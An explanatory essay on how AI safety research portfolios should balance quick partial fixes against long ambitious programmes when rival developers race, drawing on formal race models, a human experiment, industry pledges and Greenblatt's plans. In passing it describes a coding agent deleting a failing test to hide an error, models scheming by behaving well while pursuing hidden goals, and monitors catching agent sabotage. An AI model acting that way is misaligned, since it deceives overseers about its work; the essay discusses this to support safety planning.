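# How to divide AI safety research between quick partial fixes and ambitious solutions when rivals may deploy first

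## What a safety research portfolio is and who draws one up

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The people who run or fund it have to decide which projects go ahead. Suppose a team of twenty at an AI company has two options. It can improve the company's audits, the tests that look for dangerous behaviour in a model before anyone relies on it. Or it can start a five-year programme to understand how such models work inside, well enough to prove things about them. Meanwhile a rival may release a comparable model within months. Better audits would be ready for the company's next model but would still miss some failures. The programme might catch those failures, but the company and its rival will probably release several generations of models before it finishes.

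The team could also do some of both, but it would then have to work out which projects go well together. A research portfolio is a set of safety projects that a planner chooses together so that some will be useful whichever assumptions about AI prove true.

### The terms of the choice

Much of this research aims at alignment, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intent. Research plans mostly use the word more narrowly, to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. For example, if developers want a coding agent to fix a bug and it deletes the failing test so that the error message goes away, it is misaligned on that task.

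Deployment means putting a model to use, whether or not its users are customers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system is not yet used for real work. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and they may have permissions that customers' versions lack, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. According to the governance primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), developers will use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first.

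That makes the deadline for safety work earlier. Suppose a company plans to release a model in six months, but its own engineers will start using it in four. A five-month audit would finish before customers get the model but a month after the engineers start using it. Developers sometimes delay internal use. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held back full internal deployment of an advanced model to do more testing and strengthen its monitoring.

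A partial solution lowers the chance or size of some AI failures without removing them. One example is a monitor, a second model that reads what a coding agent does and flags suspicious steps to a person. It catches some sabotage but not all. A quick technique is a partial solution that a developer could use within weeks or months, as the improved audits would be. An ambitious programme aims at a general or provable solution, and its backers expect it to take years. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn the workings of a neural network into algorithms that people can read. Anthropic's 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, called it a "big, risky bet" that might eventually allow something like a code review of a model.

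Time to readiness is how long a technique needs before a developer can use it, including work beyond the research. In a made-up example, a monitor that takes six weeks to prototype and another six to fit into a company's systems has a time to readiness of twelve weeks.

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts by using a safety technique. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, which treats "alignment tax" and "safety tax" as equivalent, describes the extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the aligned system loses all of its performance. Real techniques fall somewhere between, and a developer in a race gives up some of its lead to use them. *Compute pricing and the AI safety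 tax* summarises a formal model of this trade-off, in which competitors split their spending between safety and performance.

In one real case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had forced the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a lot in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead (again an invented figure) would lose about half of it in six weeks. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than its full length, because the company's research and development continued on a smaller scale during it.

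### Krakovna's portfolio

The portfolio idea in AI safety goes back at least to Krakovna's (2017) *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She argued that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew the design, algorithms or objectives of future advanced systems. She accepted that some of their research might turn out useless, because varying the assumptions made it more likely that at least some of the teams were right.

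Krakovna wrote most about how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who expect them to be similar can test today's systems and hope that the lessons transfer. For example, if a future general AI learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward, it will presumably find cleverer ways to game the reward than today's agents do. Researchers who doubt the resemblance have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs that would be safe. Industry researchers tended towards the first view, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work, towards the second. Krakovna added that tests on current systems can teach something general even if future systems turn out quite different.

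Her other dimensions concern how to approach a given problem. One is the level of abstraction. A designer can write down some human preferences outright, such as breathable air, and leave contested ones, such as fairness, to a more abstract method. Where the two overlap, each backs up the other. Another dimension is whether to define a concept explicitly or let the system learn it from data. For explicit definition, she cited a paper that formalised an AI system's impact by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. For learning, she cited a paper in which human feedback taught an AI system to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify directly. A third dimension is modularity, which is whether developers train a single system end to end or build one from many separately trained parts, some of which limit and check the others.

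One test of a project is therefore whether it covers a reasonable assumption that other teams do not. MIRI's research was controversial, but Krakovna thought it quite useful because no other group worked from its combination of assumptions. The neglected assumptions she listed included modular systems, less popular learning algorithms and moderate similarity between present and future AI.

Parts of the essay are out of date. It never mentions large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, and its example of recent progress is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A portfolio can only cover assumptions that somebody has thought of. But a project can stay useful even if AI develops differently from what its researchers expected. Learning from human feedback, the backflip method, was later applied to language models, and by 2023 Anthropic counted it among existing safety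 techniques.

Safety experts have also disagreed about how closely human-level AI will resemble current systems. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a current language model with some changes, and four leaned towards something quite different. Two of the seven wanted to concentrate on language models regardless of how likely that route was, because researchers can study them now but cannot study a system from an unknown future paradigm. The sample is small, includes nobody from MIRI and predates the systems of the last two years, so it is decent evidence of disagreement but poor evidence about who was right.

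Anthropic's 2023 statement also describes a "portfolio approach", but it spreads the work over a different uncertainty, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, from very easy to impossible. Krakovna's dimensions don't include time, even though a project based on the right assumption can still finish after the model that needed it is in use.

### How far the comparison with finance goes

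The comparison with an investment portfolio is partly sound. An investor who owns twenty stocks that all rise and fall with one industry has not diversified much. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) applies this to the S&P 500, where a small number of technology and AI stocks drove much of the recent rise, making "AI risk" a single dominant variable. Safety projects can have the same weakness. If ten projects rely on the assumption that a model's written reasoning shows what it is computing, and that assumption is false, all ten fail together in a shared failure, where one cause defeats several safety measures at once.

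But safety planners have a different reason to spread their effort. Investors diversify to make their returns steadier, and they will usually give up some expected return for that. A safety planner has little use for steadiness and wants the largest expected reduction in risk. Splitting a team can still serve that goal. To use invented numbers for the team of twenty, suppose that all twenty on one programme have a 30% chance of success, and that ten would have a 20% chance, because the second ten people add less than the first. If the team splits between two independent programmes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If the two programmes rest on rival assumptions, only one of which can be true, the chances add up to 40%. But if the programmes succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%, and the team should not split. It also should not split if ten people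 are too few to get far. If each group of ten had only a 10% chance, two independent programmes would give 19%, which is less than the 30% from keeping the team together.

Those sums assume that one success is enough. For a method that could prove a model safe, it may be, and this is where research differs most from shares. Ten modest investments add up to a decent return, while ten half-finished proofs do not add up to a proof. (Partial solutions are more like shares in this respect, since a monitor may catch what an audit missed.)

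Research programmes also differ from financial investments in having no market price. An investor can check a share's value and sell it the same day, but nobody can look up the value of an interpretability programme or quickly retrain its staff as security engineers. Funders have to rely on expert judgement instead. *Expert Survey* (2025) collected researchers' ratings of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security and ranked the areas by "promise", which is importance multiplied by tractability. This ranking is better than nothing, and probably better than following the most visible laboratories or the prevailing paradigm, which the survey warns funders against. But experts usually lose nothing if they misjudge a research area, whereas traders lose money if they misprice a share.

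Finally, other people can copy research results. Two investors who buy the same share both collect the dividend, but when two teams invent the same monitoring method, the second usually adds little, because the first could have published it. A planner applying Krakovna's test therefore needs to know what the rest of the field is doing before deciding what a project adds. Copying also matters if a rival deploys first, because the rival can use techniques that others have published to make its model safer, provided it accepts the safety tax.

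### Four planners and what each can move

A laboratory's safety lead is closest to the models. This person can assign the safety staff, test systems that nobody outside has seen, and get a quick technique into use without persuading another organisation, but usually cannot set the release date or decide how much computing power safety gets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with shares of 50%, 5% and 45% in the reference scenario. Doubling the safety share would take a tenth of capability research's compute or a ninth of the customers', and both uses have defenders inside the company. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to give alignment research 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Only a company's leadership can make such a pledge or transfer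 staff on a large scale. Amodei, for example, announced the move of more than 100 additional Anthropic employees to safety projects, after dozens had already gone, mostly from the teams that train and run the models.

Safety leads also tend to favor certain kinds of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives priority to areas that already have empirical support and areas that appear necessary for reducing risk. It cautions that research on future problems may produce mitigations that prove infeasible or unnecessary. This approach is sensible for a company with a model to release, but someone else may have to fund research based on more unusual assumptions.

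A funder often draws up the portfolio. Funders can move money, draw new people into the field, sustain programmes that no company wants, and look for gaps between many teams' work. Krakovna credited one grant programme with diversifying safety research by bringing in people from different backgrounds. She also floated the idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter, so that grantmakers would not decide every award based on their own assumptions. But a funder cannot make a developer use the results, and a grant does not give researchers access to unreleased models.

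A government institute can set its own research programme, test the models it gets access to and advise on rules, but it cannot see everything companies do internally. Kwon and Casper reviewed American and European frameworks and found that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves what systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. California's law, for instance, requires developers to provide summaries of internal use and risk but has no mechanism for verifying them independently. Amodei has proposed giving regulators the power to block releases, as well as internal training and deployment, where they judge the risk unacceptable. This was still a proposal when he announced it, so an institute that plans its research on the assumption that it can stop a deployment may lack the power to do so.

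Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains why outsiders generally have a harder time getting developers to adopt the best safety measures. Employees who bargain with their company, perhaps by threatening to quit, can ask for the measures that add the most safety for a given burden on the company, and they can see whether it complies. Regulators and the public have less precise influence. Lawmakers have to specify countermeasures in advance, favour those that an outsider can verify, and overcome the company's lobbying. The resulting measure may be quite different from the one that would have reduced risk most. So a funder or an institute should ask of each project both how well it would work and whether anyone can get a developer to adopt it.

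An individual researcher who spends half a day a week on each of ten topics will not get far with any of them. It usually makes sense to bet on one, chosen for personal skill as much as for general promise, and let people who direct many researchers spread work across topics. The choice of employer matters about as much as the choice of topic. A Redwood Research writer thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies, using techniques that need few resources, will account for an important part of the reduction in misalignment risk, but now leans more than before towards pressing companies for bigger sacrifices. A researcher alone cannot change a company's schedule, or know for sure that anyone else is covering the assumptions their own work leaves out.

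The work goes in much the same order for all four. The planner first works out how rivalry affects the value of safety research, and how much time and cooperation to plan for. The planner then lists what the quick techniques and ambitious programmes can deliver, and ranks the partial solutions. Dividing people, money and compute soundly depends on these steps. Before committing, the planner checks whether any partial fix would bring a dangerous deployment forward, and decides what to leave to AI systems that may soon do research themselves. The planner revises the plan when a rival releases a model or slows down.

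## How rivalry changes what safety research achieves

A safety technique makes each AI system that uses it less dangerous. Developers may then move faster, which offsets some of the benefit, or they may become more willing to wait, in which case the technique does more good than its inventors expected. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of the race that show when to expect each response. These models leave out too much to give a reliable probability of disaster, but planners can use them to see which features of a race make safety research more or less valuable.

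Each model's solution is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every developer.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

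The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is large, the gaps in capability between teams are mostly too wide for a team to close by dropping its precautions. If μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. It gains s × e by winning instead of seeing a rival succeed, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team wins with probability 1/n and its win is then ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

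With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1 (invented values), two teams would take full precautions and the risk would be zero. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk would be 60%. If the five teams halved their enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, the safety level would rise to 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%.

Less obviously, information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same values, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. In this last case, the leading team can see how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. If its capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

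There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks at these values and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

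Armstrong and colleagues left safety research out of the model, but one kind is easy to add. Suppose a technique halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety. The score becomes c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so the technique has the same effect as doubling μ. For the five teams that know nothing, the risk falls from 60% to 20%, the same drop as from halving their enmity. For the two teams that know everything, it falls from 42% to 23%. Research that lowers the safety tax can therefore help a lot in a race, because developers choose more safety when they give up less speed for it.

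### A safety threshold that models can outrun

Those teams decide once, and the first AI determines the outcome. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. The model grew out of the debate about pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

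There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once the firm passes it, disaster occurs at a rate called the hazard, which may be constant or may grow with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms ignore harm to anyone else. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they took it into account.

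In the simplest case, the hazard λ is constant above the threshold and two firms both start exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g without risk and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). This profit stream is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard adds λ to the discount rate, so the stream is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

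If α − β is 0.2, an invented value, the hazard must reach 0.10 a year for pacing to be worth as much as racing when g = 0.5, but only 0.05 when g = 0.75. A hazard of 0.06, or roughly a 6% chance of disaster in a year spent above the threshold, is therefore high enough to support pacing at g = 0.75 but not at g = 0.5.

Whether racing is also an equilibrium depends on a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above it, a firm whose rival always races still gains by slowing down for a while, so both firms always racing is not an equilibrium. The table again uses invented values, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and keeps the hazard at 0.06.

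| Safety speed g | Lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium | Highest hazard at which racing is an equilibrium | Result at a hazard of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Only pacing |

When the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant one that would make racing worth the same.

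### Why the race can continue anyway

Faster safety progress favours pacing mainly because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less speed. It gives up half its possible speed at g = 0.5 and a quarter at g = 0.75.

In the middle row of the table, though, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race. If a firm expects its rival to race regardless, it gains a short safe period by slowing down but loses the lead. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader that slows until its rival draws level gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Safety research can bring two firms to the point where they could pace, but each would still need some reason to believe that the other will.

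More safety research may not eventually remove the racing equilibrium. It would if the hazard were constant, because the upper cutoff falls to zero as g approaches 1. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can survive however close g gets to 1, as long as the hazard doesn't rise too steeply. This is because the firms move away from the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

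Firms that start above the threshold would have to pause before they could pace, and during the pause their profits stop growing while the hazard continues. In the example from the table, with r = 0.35, the longest pause two level firms would accept is about three months at g = 0.75 and a little over eleven months at g = 0.9. If safety work needs longer than that to catch up, they race.

This is a real difficulty for an ambitious programme. Suppose that firms race for five years while safety advances at g = 0.5. Their models end up 2.5 units above the threshold, where a unit is one year of full-speed progress. If the programme then succeeds and raises g to 0.9, safety work still needs almost three years to catch up, and the firms won't wait that long. A quick technique that kept the gap small in the meantime would make the programme's success worth more. (The calculation assumes that the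 programme only raises the rate of progress. A proof method that lifted the threshold by several units at once could close the gap on its own.)

Fudenberg and Koh take g as given. Their firms don't pay for safety research and can't speed it up, so the model doesn't cover who would fund the work or whether each firm would leave it to the other. Both firms also face the same threshold, which in effect assumes that they have the same techniques. A monitor that one company kept to itself wouldn't raise the threshold.

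A high enough hazard stops the race in their model, but not in Tan's (2026) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's two players compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes almost everything. Since a disaster would hit both players whoever deployed, the loss from it cancels out when a player compares going first with waiting. A bigger potential disaster even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

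The two models differ mainly in whether a firm's restraint makes anyone safer. When the leader slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable AI system stops getting more dangerous, at least until the rival catches up, and the leader keeps earning in the meantime. In Tan's race, a player who waits only lets the rival run the same risk first. Tan's assumptions are probably closer to a race in which several companies are weeks apart and expect the first to win outright. If one company is clearly ahead and the others can still make money without coming first, Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model seems the better guide.

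### Whether openness about capabilities helps

Safety funders often pay for better measurement of what AI systems can do, but publishing the results has different effects in the two main models. It usually raises the risk in the 2013 model but makes pacing easier in the 2026 model.

Fudenberg and Koh examine this with a version in which a firm's new model stays hidden for a fixed lag. Only when the lag is over does the rival see the model, and only then does it earn money or create risk. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the rival reacts, and the longer the lag, the bigger the lead. In the invented example, at g = 0.75 and a hazard of 0.06, the firms can keep pacing as long as the lag is no more than about two and a half years. If the hazard is 0.051, barely enough to support pacing at all, the limit is about two and a half months. So openness matters most where the case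 for pacing is weak to begin with. (This version leaves out any danger from models that a company is using internally but hasn't released, which is another reason to want them visible.)

The models' results differ because only one model lets competitors see and respond to each other's moves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team decides only once, after learning how strong a rival is and working out how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival is doing while they still have time to respond, and the prospect of a rival's response deters each firm from speeding up.

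A funder should therefore ask what developers could do with a measurement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators work inside companies and report on internal progress. These reports would help two firms that are trying to hold each other to an agreed pace. But if two companies have no agreement, a public leaderboard showing that they are three weeks apart could make both less careful. The 2013 paper also warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

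### How much of the race comes from the prize

A developer may hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because other people bear most of the risk it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tried to measure these motives separately. In the model, three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements.

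Going slower gives safety research more time, so each extra month of delay lowers the hazard that builds up over the takeoff period. A laboratory accepts the delay only if this reduction is large enough, and for three racing laboratories the minimum is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience for profits, and 0.50 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, since arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, the minimum is 0.25% a month, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

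Removing the contest alone would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap to the common rule's result. But if the laboratories first counted all of the hazard that their own research adds, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of that gap. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger also reacts three times as strongly to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the average drops to 44%, so the prize is no longer the larger cause.

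The 7.5 points are less reliable than they look. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that figure. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and ignored risk don't explain. It would be safer to conclude only that, in this model, those two motives are too weak to make a laboratory devote half its compute to capability research.

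The most useful result for safety research is that laboratories race faster when it becomes more productive, which cancels part of the gain. A 25% higher yield would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their speed. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

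That loss is worth planning for, but whether rivals adopt a technique may matter more. Suppose that three laboratories each produce a third of the total hazard, and that a technique removes 30% (an invented figure) of the hazard from any laboratory that uses it. If only one laboratory used it, the total would fall by 10%. If all three did, the total would fall by 30%, or by 21% if faster racing then undid three-tenths of that reduction. In this example, keeping the technique private to avoid faster racing would be a mistake.

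Better safety makes laboratories speed up in Gan's model, but makes pacing more attractive to firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One reason for the difference is that Gan's laboratories choose a single research share for the whole period and can't respond to each other. Another is that every speed carries some risk in Gan's model, and better safety research makes a given speed less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a safe speed, and safety progress makes it more profitable.

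This distinction roughly matches the one between partial solutions and ambitious programmes. A monitor that catches more sabotage makes going fast less risky, and may fix the problem that was making a company wait, so a planner should expect developers to speed up and lose some of the safety gain. A method that let developers reliably identify safe models would act more like a threshold they could use to set their pace. Some quick techniques might also do this, such as an evaluation that several companies agree to treat as a limit.

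In Gan's model, even large increases in safety effort achieve less than coordination. If every laboratory spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing probability would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. If one laboratory alone cut its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35% and the probability would fall from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

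As in the 2013 work, the number of laboratories matters. The probability of racing is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

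### People playing the race in a laboratory

All of these results assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

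Each Unsafe choice also added to a player's risk of a setback, but only if they won. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk, which the researchers had set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and their general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict how they played. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10% and about 56% of the time at each higher maximum.

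At the 90% level, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over a race of average length, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each.

The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by roughly a third. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these effects only after their predictions had failed, so both need a new experiment to confirm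 them.

Applying the percentages to companies would be a mistake. Anonymous individuals made quick decisions for a few pounds, with no board, regulator or reputation to think about. Only the winner could suffer the setback, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, including the developer that came second. Participants also couldn't improve safety through research. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to the unsafe play.

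The tendency to answer a rival's risky move with one's own may carry over, since the formal models predict something similar and executives plausibly feel the same pull. A planner could treat this as a reason to have safeguards ready before a rival's release, because the pressure to match it will be strongest once it happens.

Language models are not a good substitute for human players here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common way of playing. Some could recall the rules well but tracked the state of the race poorly, and rewording the game could change their choices.

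### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies can try to change the race by making promises to each other or the public. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

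It also has no terms about speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits could reduce risk if they led companies to do more or better safety work, though companies would use some of that gain to develop faster. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

A promise about speed would be harder to keep. Each of Gan's three laboratories would gain by speeding up again from the coordinated pace, so a voluntary pledge among them would fail. A company that delays on its own, as several did for short periods in 2026, gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

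A company could instead promise restraint as long as its rivals do the same. Such a rule can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even though it can look like an excuse. Both firms pace until one breaks away, after which both race for good. That threat gives each firm a reason to hold back, but only if the firms can see each other's progress and joint pacing is worth more to them than joint racing.

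In another pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the firm that is behind go at full speed until it draws level. Under a policy that loosened whenever any rival released a comparable model, this catching up would count as a breach and could restart a race that was about to end. It would be better to loosen the policy when a rival moves past the agreed limit.

A promise to hold back only while the company has a comfortable lead is weaker still. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best-informed leader takes more care when its lead is larger, even without a promise. Such a promise would mostly commit a company to what it would have done anyway, and it would lapse when the race was closest.

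A safety lead whose company has terms like these should work out which safeguards the company would keep if the condition failed. Suppose a rival's release allowed the company to skip a six-week audit, but a monitor that runs alongside the model caused no delay. The company would probably drop the audit and keep the monitor, so the plan for a close race should assume only the monitor is in place.

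## Deciding how much time and cooperation to plan for

Planners who assume a close race will leave out work that would be useful if governments agreed to slow down, but those who assume a slowdown may have nothing ready if the race stays close. Since planners can't know which they will face, it helps to write down a few scenarios and ask what each project would achieve under each one.

The scenarios should differ in ways that would change the choice of projects, mainly in how long it will be before AI becomes dangerously capable, how much time and money developers will give up for safety, and how hard alignment turns out to be. A planner also has to define "dangerously capable". One reasonable definition is able to do most AI research without people, because from then on models may improve faster than people can check them.

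*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends planning across several futures at once. It cites a report in which Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures and the conditions each would need to end well. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", which by the paper's account depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions helps in comparing plans. If a plan needs five independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance (invented figures), it has a 33% chance of working, compared with 64% for a plan that needs only two.

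### What people can change and what they can't

Difficulty belongs on its own axis because nobody can choose it. Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* places it in the "problem profile", which covers facts set by nature. One such fact is whether a training method tends to produce models that scheme, meaning that they behave well while secretly working towards other goals. Carlsmith puts choices, such as how long a company waits before it relies on such a model, in the "competence profile".

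To estimate the overall chance of failure, a planner multiplies the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance of failing at that level, then adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 60% chance of being moderately difficult, with a 10% chance of failure, and a 40% chance of being hard, with a 60% chance of failure. The total is 6% + 24%, or 30%. Halving the chance of failure in the moderate case would lower the total by three percentage points, while reducing the chance of failure in the hard case from 60% to 50% would lower it by four.

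Carlsmith complains that many approaches seem to include no plan for what to do if the problem is hard. But he doesn't think planners should insist on safety under the worst technical assumptions, since that may be very difficult to achieve and other work may do more good.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) contains the best-known scenarios for political will. Despite the title, it describes five plans, ordered from most political will to least. The table follows a published summary of the post and shows the time for safety work under each plan, not the time until dangerous AI arrives.

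| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | What people would try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years | Use the lead for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | Two to nine months | Make a quick, possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems |
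| D | A small team works inside a company with little interest | No dedicated period, and limited compute | Get useful research out of the models and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Almost none | Build political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems take over the safety work from people, so its success depends on whether those systems are trustworthy.

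According to the summary, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the gap is large enough to affect how research should be divided. On his figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 6.8 points, which few technical projects could match. The summary still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, and emphasizes the role of company staff and leaders. That makes sense if Plan A is very hard to achieve and people inside companies can improve C and D directly.

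AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail what a Plan A could look like, with American and Chinese government action delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a US-China "verified slowdown" in which several companies advance slowly and openly, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants them to be transparent about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

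Even with this slowdown, models would still improve quickly, and safety techniques would have to keep up with them for ten years. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

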